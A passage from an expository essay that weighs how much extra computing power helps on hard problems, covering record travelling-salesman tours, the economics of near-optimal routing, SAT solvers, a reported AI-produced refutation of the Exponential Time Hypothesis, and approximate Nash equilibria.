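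In the worst case, the bound from the rules in step 2 alone can be poor. Theorists conjecture that the best tour can be up to 4/3 times as long as this bound. *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP* (Jin, Klein and Williamson, 2026) calls this one of the most famous conjectures in the field, though its own result covers only a special class of instances. On real maps, cutting planes usually bring the bound within a small fraction of a percent of the best tour's length.

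### Sweden, South Korea and the world

According to the University of Waterloo's *Sweden Computation Log*, researchers found a nearly optimal tour of all 24,978 cities, towns and villages in Sweden after about five days on a single 500 MHz processor. That tour, which they had by 24 August 2001, was 855,683 units long. It was only 0.01% longer than the shortest possible tour, or about 7 kilometres in a trip of roughly 72,500 kilometres. Helsgaun found a tour of 855,597 units in March 2003. In May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor, Concorde proved that no shorter tour exists.

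The largest road-network tour anyone has proven optimal is a walk to 81,998 bars in South Korea. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* gives the number of possible tours as 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes, and the length of the shortest as just over 178 days. Within an hour of receiving the data in December 2024, Helsgaun had a tour that was 0.09% longer than the shortest, or less than four hours. He found an optimal tour the next day, but the proof took until March 2025.

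The Waterloo team has solved five road maps of this kind:

| Map | Stops | Solved | Subproblems after splitting | Total processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US historic sites | 49,603 | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years |
| UK pubs | 49,687 | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years |
| Dutch monuments | 57,912 | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years |
| Japanese shops | 40,426 | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years |
| Korean bars | 81,998 | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years |

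The Korean map has 65% more stops than the British one but took less than a fifth of the processor time to solve. The team achieved this mainly by spending longer on cutting planes and comparing 16 ways of splitting a problem before choosing one. They have only one instance of this size, so they can't rule out luck.

Nobody has proved a tour optimal for the world map of 1,904,711 cities. The best tour listed on the University of Waterloo's *World TSP* page, which Yuichi Nagata found in October 2025, is about 7.5 million kilometres long. It is 44 metres shorter than the previous record and at most 0.0471% longer than the optimum. Gwern's figure of 0.0474% for this map matches a tour from 2011, not 2007, which is when Concorde established the bound. So in 14 years of faster computers and better programs, the gap fell by only 0.0003 percentage points. Much of the remaining gap may come from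 a weak bound, as it did for Sweden, where the tour was already optimal before the proof was finished.

All these gaps are far below the 0.86% that no fast method can guarantee. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about specially constructed worst cases rather than maps of real places like these.

### What the last 0.1% is worth

Suppose a delivery company spends $100 million a year on driving, and its routes are within 0.1% of optimal. The best possible routes would cost at least $100 million ÷ 1.001, or about $99.9 million. Unlimited compute could therefore save the company at most about $100,000 a year. That limit would hold even if P = NP and the computer found perfect routes instantly, so it makes little difference to the company whether the problem is hard.

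Now suppose the company's drivers choose their own routes, which are 10% longer than necessary. Perfect routes would save about $9.1 million. Software that gets within 0.1% of the optimum would save about $9 million, and a rival could buy the same software. Gwern's example of a shipping company that gains a great deal by removing the last 1 or 2% of waste applies only if the company still has that much waste.

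The parcel company UPS is a real example of a firm with more room to improve. It began modernising its delivery operations in 2003 and later introduced ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation), which plans a daily route for each of about 55,000 American drivers. UPS said the system cost more than $295 million to build and deploy, and expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year.

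These are UPS's own estimates, and they appear to come from multiplying two figures. UPS has said that ORION shortens an average route by six to eight miles a day, and that cutting one mile per driver per day saves up to $50 million a year. If the saving per mile is overestimated, so is the total. Even if the estimates are right, the gain was only about 0.5 to 0.7% of UPS's 2016 revenue of roughly $61 billion. That is a good return on the investment, but it did not drive other parcel companies out of business.

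### Traffic, time windows and unknown demand

A dispatcher could object that these record tours have little to do with an ordinary working day. The distances are fixed, there is only one traveller, and no customer has to be home at a particular time. The Korean data originally listed 90,680 bars, but the researchers kept only one at each set of coordinates because they could not measure the time spent in lifts or on stairs. Even the assumption that a trip is equally long in both directions often fails in practice. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* makes the similar point that a mathematical model may omit road closures and delivery windows.

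Some of these complications make little difference to the argument. LKH can handle travel times that differ by direction by splitting each place into an arrival point and a departure point. Time at the customer's door leaves even less to gain from better routes because, as Liu and colleagues show, it adds the same total to every tour. If a driver spends half the day at doors, a route that takes 1% too long to drive wastes only 0.5% of the day.

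It is harder to tell how much is left to gain with several vans that have limited loads and promised delivery times, because lower bounds for such problems are often weaker. On standard test problems with load limits and up to 1,000 customers, the best heuristics typically come within a few tenths of a percent of the best known solution. But for many of the larger problems, nobody has proved that the best known solution is optimal. So I would trust the 0.1% figure less for a fleet than for a single van.

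The objection is strongest where the planner lacks information. A route that is perfect for the morning's forecast can be poor by noon. UPS later changed ORION to recalculate routes during the day as traffic and collections changed, and expected this to save another two to four miles per driver. On a 100-mile route, closing a 0.1% gap between the planned route and the best possible one would save a tenth of a mile, so the expected saving from newer information was at least 20 times as large. Recalculating takes compute, but an ordinary server can plan a route of 150 stops very well in seconds.

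Drivers also know things the company's map leaves out, such as where a van can park and which gate is locked. In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a contest to predict the order in which experienced drivers make deliveries, which often differs from the shortest route. Helsgaun won it with William Cook, who leads the Waterloo work, and Stephan Held. They used a local search much like LKH's and added rules inferred from the drivers' past routes.

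A very capable AI might find still larger savings by changing the list of stops, for example by moving a depot or persuading customers in the same street to accept the same delivery day. The 0.1% bound doesn't cover such changes, since it applies only to a given list of stops and distances. But to judge whether a new depot would pay for itself, the AI would need to know where next year's customers will be and what they will tolerate. A company with more vans on the road would collect more of that information, but more processors would not supply it.

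## Satisfiability: how much of the theory of hardness was conjecture

A delivery tour that is 1% too long still delivers the parcels. Other tasks have no near misses. A school timetable either avoids every clash or it doesn't, and a chip either gives the right answer for every input or has a bug. Engineers often translate such questions into satisfiability problems such as 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of the variables makes every clause of a formula true. This formula has three clauses:

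- *a* or *b* or *c*
- not-*a* or not-*b* or *c*
- *a* or not-*b* or not-*c*

Three variables have eight possible settings, and each of these clauses excludes one. The top clause, for example, excludes the setting in which all three variables are false. Five settings remain, so the formula is satisfiable. With 300 variables and 1,300 clauses, each clause still excludes an eighth of all settings, but the excluded groups overlap, and nobody can see at a glance whether any setting remains.

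### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Trying every setting of *n* variables takes 2ⁿ steps, but a simple method takes only about 1.84ⁿ. At least one part of the clause "*x* or *y* or *z*" has to be true, so a program can try *x* true, then *x* false with *y* true, then *x* and *y* false with *z* true. These attempts settle one, two and three variables, and the program repeats the process on the variables that remain. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that an algorithm published by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer in 1985 takes about 1.618ⁿ steps. Kovacs-Deak (2021) lists later records of 1.3303ⁿ for methods without randomness and 1.308ⁿ for methods with it, and further refinements brought the second figure to about 1.307ⁿ. For 100 variables, 1.307ⁿ is about 400 billion steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for trying every setting.

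All these methods still take exponential time. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the worst formulas. The strong version, SETH, concerns *k*-SAT, in which clauses have up to *k* variables. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is some *k* for which no method solves *k*-SAT in 2^((1 − ε)*n*) steps, so any fixed saving in the exponent disappears as clauses get longer.

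Researchers wanted these conjectures because P ≠ NP, the assumption behind most of the earlier results, excludes only polynomial methods. A hard problem might still take 2ⁿ steps or only 2^(√*n*), which for *n* = 100 is the difference between 10³⁰ and about 1,000. ETH excludes the second possibility for 3-SAT, and this can carry over to other problems. Suppose we can translate every 3-SAT formula with *n* variables into a network of 10*n* points that has some property exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A method that tested networks of *N* points for this property in 2^(√*N*) steps would then solve 3-SAT in 2^(√(10*n*)) steps, so if ETH is true, no such method exists.

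Under ETH, finding the largest group of mutually linked points in a network takes exponential time, and finding such a group of *k* points can't be done much faster than by trying every group of that size, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Anthropic estimates that more than 800 published papers assumed ETH, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

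### Two proofs that the hypothesis is false

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that ETH is false, which one of its AI models had produced. Anthropic followed within hours with a proof by its own model. Both companies said that their models had found the proofs on 16 October, and both supplied versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT, and *k*-SAT for any fixed *k*, in

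2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)) steps,

times a polynomial in the size of the formula. The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. Because √log *n* grows faster than log log *n*, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n*. For large enough formulas it falls below *cn* for any fixed *c* > 0, which is what ETH excludes. SETH implies ETH, so it fails too.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one form of the algorithm in plain terms. It counts the settings that satisfy a formula, which also shows whether there are any. Counting is much easier if the formula splits. When 100 variables form two groups of 50 and no clause mentions both groups, a program can count each group separately and multiply the results. That takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split like this, so the algorithm works out the count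 from related formulas that nearly do:

1. For each setting, it gives every clause a score of 1 if the setting satisfies it and 0 if not, then multiplies the scores. Adding these products over all settings gives the count.
2. It adds a dial, *T*, that changes what some clauses read. Instead of *b*, for example, a clause might read (1 − *T*) × *b* + *T* × *c*. At *T* = 0 that is just *b*. At *T* = 1 it is *c*, and the clause no longer has any link to *b*.
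3. It computes the total at dial positions where so many links have gone that the formula almost splits.
4. The total is a polynomial in *T*, so enough values and slopes determine the whole curve. The algorithm follows the curve back to *T* = 0 and reads off the count.

Dias and Lima illustrate this with two short clauses, "*a* or *b*" and "*b* or *c*", which five of the eight settings satisfy. Replacing *b* in the second clause with (1 − *T*) × *b* + *T* × *c* makes the total 5 − 2*T*. At *T* = 1 the second clause depends only on *c*, so the formula splits into two parts that share no variables. The variables *a* and *b* have three satisfying settings and *c* has one, giving 3 × 1 = 3. The slope is −2, so moving back from *T* = 1 to *T* = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5, the correct count.

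In a large formula, no dial position cuts every link. The groups therefore share a few summaries, such as the number of true variables in a group, and the algorithm has to try every combination of their values. The slopes also take a lot of computation, because the links return as soon as the dial moves. Making the groups smaller requires more summaries, and using fewer dial positions requires more slopes. Most of the work in the proof is keeping the total computation well below 2ⁿ steps. OpenAI gets its best bound with a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network, and Anthropic's algorithm also works this way.

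### Where the review stands

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had long doubted ETH in public, are helping to organise an independent review of the proofs. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, they warned against taking their participation as certification and asked OpenAI for all its raw data. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and to pay for a conference. In early December, Eurasia Review reported no verdict and said mathematicians were still working out how the results fit together.

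The evidence that ETH is false is already strong, however. Two companies reached the same conclusion with different models, and a computer has checked the formal versions of their proofs. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but that bound still refutes ETH. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali have each written simpler proofs, and Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass added another argument on 25 November. The formal statement in a Lean proof can differ from the intended one, but checking a claim as short as "ETH is false" for this problem is much easier than checking a sixty-page argument. Fortnow had not verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that ETH is false.

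P versus NP remains open. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic also published proofs, with Lean versions, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that dates from 1979. Root.cz reported that there was no public record of a full human review. Even a correct proof of VP ≠ VNP would not settle P versus NP.

### An improvement too distant to use

The new algorithm's bound beats the older one only for formulas with more than roughly 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, a number with 169 digits. This is the author's own estimate, and it assumes that the hidden constant is 1 and that logarithms are to base 2. The older bound of 1.307ⁿ equals 2^(0.386*n*), so the new one is lower only when log log *n* / √log *n* is below 0.386. For a formula with a million variables, the new bound is about 2^967,000 steps and the old one about 2^386,000. OpenAI's paper uses natural logarithms, which would lower the crossover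 to about 2²⁶¹ variables, still within a factor of 100 of the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

Assuming a hidden constant of 1 is also far too generous. Dias and Lima extracted the actual constants from OpenAI's best proof, for formulas in which the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables. The proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. They stress that the formula's size would have that many digits, so nobody could ever write such a formula down.

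Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculates that the algorithm overtakes the best known methods for general 3-SAT at about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, and estimates that improvements could lower this to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). The preprint, which Majdoddin wrote with Anthropic's Claude models, also contains a proof that no algorithm built on the same plan can gain anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. If the proof is correct, better constants will not be enough to make the algorithm usable without another idea.

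A central conjecture about hardness has probably been disproved, but this does not make any formula that anyone will ever write down easier to solve. Impagliazzo told The Standard that he expected "no immediate consequences for almost all people", though he added that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough.

### What fell and what stands

| Claim | Assumption | Status if the new proofs are correct |
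|---|---|---|
| No polynomial method solves 3-SAT | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction above 7/8 of the clauses in MAX-3SAT | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No fast method can guarantee a metric tour shorter than 117/116 times the optimum | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some *c* > 0 | ETH | False |
| Finding the largest set of points in a network with no links between them takes exponential time | ETH | False |
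| Finding the shortest tour of *n* points on a flat map takes at least 2^(*c*√*n*) steps for some *c* > 0 | ETH | Unproven, though a slightly weaker bound has other support |

The lower bound in the last row, like many others that relied on ETH, has lost its proof but may still be true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many such bounds survive almost unchanged under an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can solve satisfiability for a formula of length *L* in 2^(*L*^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power of *L* below 1 in the exponent. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because a logarithm grows more slowly than any power, so *n* divided by √log *n* eventually exceeds *n*^0.99. For the shortest tour on a flat map, the exponent in the lower bound drops from √*n*, or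 *n*^0.5, to *n*^0.49 or any other fixed power below one half.

This makes some of the early reactions look too gloomy. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reported that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need re-examination. If Brunner and colleagues are right, many results of this kind need only a small change in an exponent. Some work on approximate Nash equilibria also relied on ETH.

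The new speed-up also doesn't carry over to every hard problem. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem in general, because the translation into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Even a small increase in variables can cancel the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems whose solution has to be a connected part of a network. A natural way to express connection in a formula needs about *n* log *n* variables for *n* points. Substituting *n* log *n* for *n* in even the sharper bound of 2^(O(*n*/√log *n*)), which applies when clauses are at most a fixed multiple of variables, gives an exponent of about *n*√log *n*, which is worse than trying every subset of the points.

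In *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) got around this obstacle for a very general task. The task is to decide whether a machine that may guess one bit at each of *t* steps has any sequence of guesses that leads it to accept. Trying every sequence takes about 2ᵗ steps, and the standard translation into 3-SAT needs *t* log *t* variables. Strassle and Subercaseaux cut the computation into short blocks and translate each block separately, which removes the extra logarithm and reduces the number of steps to 2^(O(*t*/√log *t*)). The theoretical gain therefore extends well beyond 3-SAT, but it is just as small.

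This episode weakens one kind of sceptical argument about computing power. Adams asked critics of AI to match the rigour of complexity theory, but hundreds of results in that field had rested on a conjecture that a leading expert openly doubted. The results that rest on P ≠ NP are more secure.

### How programs solve formulas in practice

The programs that engineers use, called SAT solvers, have improved for 30 years without any help from better worst-case bounds. Most of them use conflict-driven clause learning, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in their solver GRASP in 1996. It works as follows:

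1. Guess the value of a variable.
2. Work out what the guess forces. If all parts of a clause but one are false, the remaining part must be true.
3. Keep guessing until every variable has a value, which solves the formula, or until some clause has no true part left.
4. After such a conflict, trace the forced values back to the guesses that caused them, and add a new clause that forbids this combination.
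5. Undo guesses back to the point where the new clause forces a value, and continue from there. If a conflict occurs without any guesses, the formula has no solution.

Suppose a formula contains the clauses "not-*a* or not-*d* or *e*", "not-*a* or not-*e* or *f*" and "not-*d* or not-*e* or not-*f*". The solver guesses that *a* is true, then guesses 50 unrelated variables, then guesses that *d* is true. The first clause then forces *e* to be true, the second forces *f* to be true, and the third forces *f* to be false. Only *a* and *d* caused the conflict, so the solver adds the clause "not-*a* or not-*d*". It drops the 50 unrelated guesses, sets *d* to false and never again tries making both *a* and *d* true. A simpler program would go back one guess at a time and might run into the same conflict under a huge number of settings of the other 50 variables.

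In 2001 a group at Princeton University made this much faster with a solver called Chaff. It checked far fewer clauses after each guess and gave priority to guessing variables from recent conflicts. Modern solvers also restart often, discard learned clauses that seem useless, and simplify the formula as they go.

### Why a million variables can be easier than 500

Solvers often handle industrial formulas with millions of variables, partly because most of these variables depend on others. In a formula that describes a circuit, the inputs determine the value of every internal wire, so a few correct guesses can settle thousands of variables. Such formulas also tend to consist of loosely connected clusters, because engineers build chips and programs out of parts. A short learned clause can then rule out many settings. But Vijay Ganesh and Moshe Vardi's review, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness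 of SAT Solvers* (2020), found no measure of structure that fully explains which formulas are easy.

Random formulas have no such structure. The hardest have about 4.26 clauses per variable, close to the point where formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. Proving that one of these has no solution can take a solver hours, even with only several hundred variables. Satisfiable random formulas are often much easier. Survey propagation, a method physicists developed in the early 2000s, solves formulas with a million variables at about 4.2 clauses per variable. Ciphers lead to small formulas that are hard by design. Solvers fail to recover a modern cipher's 128-bit key because the designers made every output bit depend on every bit of the key.

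Conflict-driven solvers have limits that don't depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture. Whenever such a solver finds that a formula has no solution, its learned clauses amount to a proof in a simple logical system called resolution. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that random unsatisfiable formulas with enough clauses almost always need resolution proofs of exponential length, which more processors can't shorten.

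But this limit applies to one method, and another method may avoid it. The standard example is a formula stating that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes with no two sharing. This is obviously impossible, yet Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the impossibility grow exponentially with the number of holes. A basic conflict-driven solver already becomes slow at about a dozen holes, while a solver that can reason by counting finishes almost immediately.

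### Better methods or faster machines

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider compared two decades of progress in software and hardware. They ran modern solvers on a computer about 20 years old, and solvers of that age on a modern computer. They concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Thorsten Koch and colleagues made a similar comparison for integer programming, the technique used to prove tours optimal. They estimated that hardware had become about 20 times faster and that better algorithms had added a further speedup of about 50 times. The second figure understates the improvement in algorithms because it leaves out problems that the old programs couldn't solve in any reasonable time. Under the 1.307ⁿ bound,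 by contrast, a machine 20 times faster can handle only 11 more variables in the same time.

Computing power still helps when a problem divides well. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to settle whether the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour. The solver found such a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof took about two days on 800 processor cores. No machine could have checked all 2^7,825 colourings, but the three researchers divided the problem so that each core had a manageable share.

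Computing power can also help by producing better solvers. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), by Cunxi Yu and colleagues at Nvidia, describes AI agents that repeatedly rewrote solvers' code, tested each version and kept the improvements. The agents started with solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, the field's annual contest, and the paper reports that the resulting solvers outperformed the human-designed winners of 2025. This is better evidence for the practical value of AI than the refutation of ETH, because people can run these solvers on real formulas. It is a much smaller advance than the refutation, however, because the agents improved programs of a kind that already worked, and the proven limits of resolution still apply to any solver that relies on it.

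### What a solved formula is worth

A formula is either solved or not, so a better solver answers questions that earlier solvers couldn't, rather than giving slightly better answers. A single answer can be worth a lot. In 1994 Intel set aside $475 million to deal with a division error in its Pentium processor. Chip makers have since relied much more on mathematical verification, and SAT solvers carry out a large part of it.

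A United States government auction shows how a faster solver can save money. In 2016 and 2017 the Federal Communications Commission bought back television stations' broadcasting rights for about $10 billion and sold the frequencies to mobile phone companies for almost $20 billion. It offered each station a falling price. Before lowering a price, it had to know that the station could still fit into the remaining channels without interference if its owner refused the offer. SATFC, a solver built by Kevin Leyton-Brown's group at the University of British Columbia, ran these checks. If it ran out of time, the price stayed where it was, so each unfinished check could make the government pay more than necessary.

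That auction had one buyer and no competitor with a worse solver. Between rivals, this kind of advantage would be hard to keep, because many of the best solvers are free to download. But a company with a much better private solver could verify larger chips than its competitors, or find flaws in other people's software that they can't find themselves. The solver's value would depend on how many important questions are slightly too hard for the public ones, which is hard to judge from the size of a formula.

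## Approximate Nash equilibria: when no fast method can find a stable strategy

In an auction, a negotiation or a war, each side's best choice depends on what the other does. Game theorists usually analyse such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, provided that players may choose at random, but his proof gave no practical way to find it.

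### A game on a tram

Suppose a passenger decides whether to buy a ticket and an inspector decides whether to check the tram. The table gives their payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, with the passenger's first.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Passenger pays** | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6, 1 |
| **Passenger dodges** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the passenger always pays, the inspector does better by staying away. The passenger then does better by dodging, so the inspector does better by checking again. An equilibrium therefore needs some randomness. If the inspector checks 40% of the time, dodging earns the passenger 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 on average, the same as paying. If the passenger pays half the time, staying away earns the inspector 0.5 on average, the same as checking. With these probabilities, neither can gain by switching, so they form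 a Nash equilibrium, and the game has no other.

Now suppose the inspector checks half the time instead, while the passenger still pays half the time. Paying earns the passenger 0.6 and dodging earns 0.5, for an average of 0.55, so the passenger could gain 0.05 by always paying. The inspector earns 0.5 either way and can't gain by switching. Since neither player can gain more than 0.05, this is a 0.05-approximate equilibrium. In general, an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by switching alone. An exact equilibrium has ε = 0, and if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every choice of strategies is a 1-approximate equilibrium.

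### Why two-player zero-sum games are easy

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins whatever the other loses, so each player can look for the probabilities of playing each option that guarantee the best expected payoff. The unknowns are these probabilities and a number *v*, which the player makes as large as possible while keeping the expected payoff at least *v* against every option the opponent has. This is a linear program, the same type of problem that gives lower bounds on tours, and computers solve it quickly. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two players' best guarantees always meet at the same value, so a pair of such strategies is an equilibrium.

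Players can reach an approximate equilibrium of such a game by trial and error. The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden told Communications of the ACM that two players with a million options each would need only about 100 rounds if they choose at random but favour the options that have worked well so far.

*Computing Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2009) points out that nobody has found a fast method for general games. In these games, the inspector's loss is not always the passenger's gain, so neither can plan by assuming that the other wants to do as much harm as possible. If we knew which options each player uses in equilibrium, a linear program could find the probabilities, because all the options a player uses must have the same expected payoff. But when each player has 50 options, there are about 10³⁰ ways to choose the two sets of options.

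### A problem that always has an answer

In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou measure this difficulty using PPAD, a complexity class that Papadimitriou defined in the 1990s. NP-hardness doesn't suit the task because it concerns questions such as whether a formula has a solution, but a game always has an equilibrium. The standard PPAD problem is END-OF-A-LINE.

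Suppose a network has 2¹⁰⁰ points, each with at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out. Nobody could draw it, but two short programs describe it, one giving the next point after any point and the other giving the previous one. We also know one point that has an arrow leading out and none leading in. The network can contain only separate lines and loops, so the known point must be the start of a line, and that line must end somewhere. The task is to find its end, or either end of another line.

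An answer certainly exists, and anyone can check a proposed answer by running the two programs. Following the arrows eventually leads to one, but the line could pass through most of the 2¹⁰⁰ points, which would take a computer trillions of years at a billion steps a second. The programs' code may reveal a shortcut for some networks, but nobody knows a method that finds one for every network.

PPAD contains the search problems that translate into END-OF-A-LINE. Two-player games belong to it because the Lemke-Howson algorithm of 1964 finds an equilibrium by following a line of this kind, which can be exponentially long. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved the harder direction, that any instance of END-OF-A-LINE translates into a game. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, gives a version with two players, Alice and Bob.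 In outline, it works like this:

1. Thread the lines through a cube with many dimensions. Define a function that moves every point of the cube, except that points near the ends of lines stay almost where they are.
2. Let Alice and Bob each choose a point through their strategies. Alice earns more the closer her point is to Bob's. Bob earns more the closer his point is to the place where the function sends Alice's.
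3. Both are satisfied only if their points coincide and the function leaves that point where it is. Such a point reveals the end of a line.

A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore also solve END-OF-A-LINE and every other problem in PPAD quickly. The first proof, in 2005, covered games with four or more players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended it to two-player games, which surprised many specialists.

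These early results concerned exact equilibria or, as *Pure-Circuit* (2022) recounts, approximations with an exponentially small ε. Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng then showed that the problem is just as hard when ε shrinks only as fast as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of options. So unless all of PPAD is easy, no method can run in time polynomial in both *n* and 1/ε. The knapsack problem has such a method, which makes games harder to approximate than knapsack, even though knapsack is NP-hard.

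The assumption that PPAD is hard is stronger than P ≠ NP. If P = NP, END-OF-A-LINE is easy, because its answers are easy to check, but it might be easy even if P ≠ NP. Cryptographers have given the assumption some support by proving that PPAD is hard if two standard problems in cryptography are hard.

### The sampling algorithm

Chen, Deng and Teng's result left open whether a fast method could achieve a fixed ε, such as 0.1, in games of every size. In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta had come close. They proved that every two-player game with *n* options each has an ε-approximate equilibrium in which each player picks at random from a list of only 12 ln *n* / ε² options, with repeats allowed. Here ln is the natural logarithm. The reasoning is similar to that behind an opinion poll:

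1. Take an exact equilibrium. Nobody has to know what it is, since Nash's theorem guarantees that it exists.
2. Draw *k* options for each player at random, using the equilibrium probabilities. Let each player choose evenly from the resulting list.
3. Against such a list, each of the opponent's options earns the average of *k* payoffs between 0 and 1. An average of *k* random draws is typically within about 1/√*k* of its true value, so an error of ε requires *k* to be proportional to 1/ε².
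4. All *n* of the opponent's options need to be this close at once. The chance of a large error falls exponentially as *k* grows, so an extra factor of ln *n* is enough.
5. Every option now earns almost what it earned in the exact equilibrium, where nothing did better than the options in use. No switch can therefore gain more than ε.

If a random draw can produce a suitable pair of lists, at least one such pair exists. A program can find it by trying every pair and checking how much either player could gain by switching strategy. Each player has at most *n*ᵏ ordered lists, and *k* grows with the logarithm of *n*. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) gives the running time as *n*^(O(log *n* / ε²)). This growth, called quasi-polynomial, eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n* but stays far below 2ⁿ.

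In real games, though, the list can be too long to help. If each player has 1,000 options, ln *n* is about 6.91, and for ε = 0.1 the formula gives a list of about 8,290 options, eight times as many as the player has. At this ε, the list is shorter than the full set of options only when *n* exceeds about 11,200.

For ε = 0.5, the list has 332 entries, and each player has about 10³²³ possible lists, ignoring order. Brute force, which tries every set of options that a player might use, would involve only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) sets for each player and would find an exact equilibrium. So at this size the sampling algorithm is worse than brute force, partly because the constant 12 is larger than necessary. A more careful version of the argument above needs only 67 entries, but each player still has about 10¹⁰⁷ possible lists.

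More computing power makes almost no difference here. If one computer could finish the search for 1,000 options at ε = 0.5 with the original constant, a computer a million times faster could finish it for only about 1,010.

### What fast methods guarantee

A much simpler method, which Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou published in 2006, achieves ε = 0.5 almost instantly. On the tram, it could go as follows:

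1. Pick any option for the passenger, say paying.
2. Find the inspector's best reply, which is to stay away.
3. Find the passenger's best reply to that, which is to dodge.
4. Let the passenger choose evenly between paying and dodging, while the inspector stays away.

Half the time, the passenger is already playing a best reply, so switching can gain at most half of the payoff scale. The inspector's choice is a best reply to what the passenger does half the time, so the same limit applies. The result in this example is better than the guarantee, because the passenger earns 0.8 on average and could gain only 0.2 by always dodging, while the inspector earns 0.5 and can't gain by switching.

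By 2008 researchers had lowered the guarantee to 0.3393. It stayed there for about fifteen years, until Argyrios Deligkas, Michail Fasoulakis and Evangelos Markakis lowered it to 1/3 plus an arbitrarily small margin. On some games their method does no better than its guarantee, so a sharper analysis could not improve that guarantee. Li and Li (2026) report a new method that guarantees about 0.30954 in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*. Jaillet and Farina reach about 0.293 for symmetric games, in which both players have the same options and payoffs. Their method works by solving only zero-sum games, first to find a strategy and then to repair it up to a fixed number of times. These last two results come from unreviewed preprints from October 2026.

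Li and Li started looking for a better method after a correspondent, Davit Gondauri, sent them a preprint claiming to improve on 1/3 by 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵. They found their method with the help of OpenAI's Codex, which proposed and refined candidate algorithms and developed the proof of the guarantee. The final algorithm combines the approach behind the 0.3393 guarantee with ways of mixing strategies from Li and Li's earlier work. Computing power thus seems to have done more here by helping people find a better algorithm than it could have by running the old ones for longer.

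A guarantee of 0.31 is still weak. If payoffs range from nothing to $1 million, a player might be able to gain $310,000 by switching strategies. Typical results are much better, though. In *An Empirical Study of Finding Approximate Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2015), John Fearnley, Tobenna Igwe and Rahul Savani tested methods on games with up to 2,000 options per player. Many games in the standard test collection had very good approximate equilibria that were easy to find. The researchers had to construct special games to bring the best methods close to their worst-case guarantees.

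### Rubinstein's lower bound

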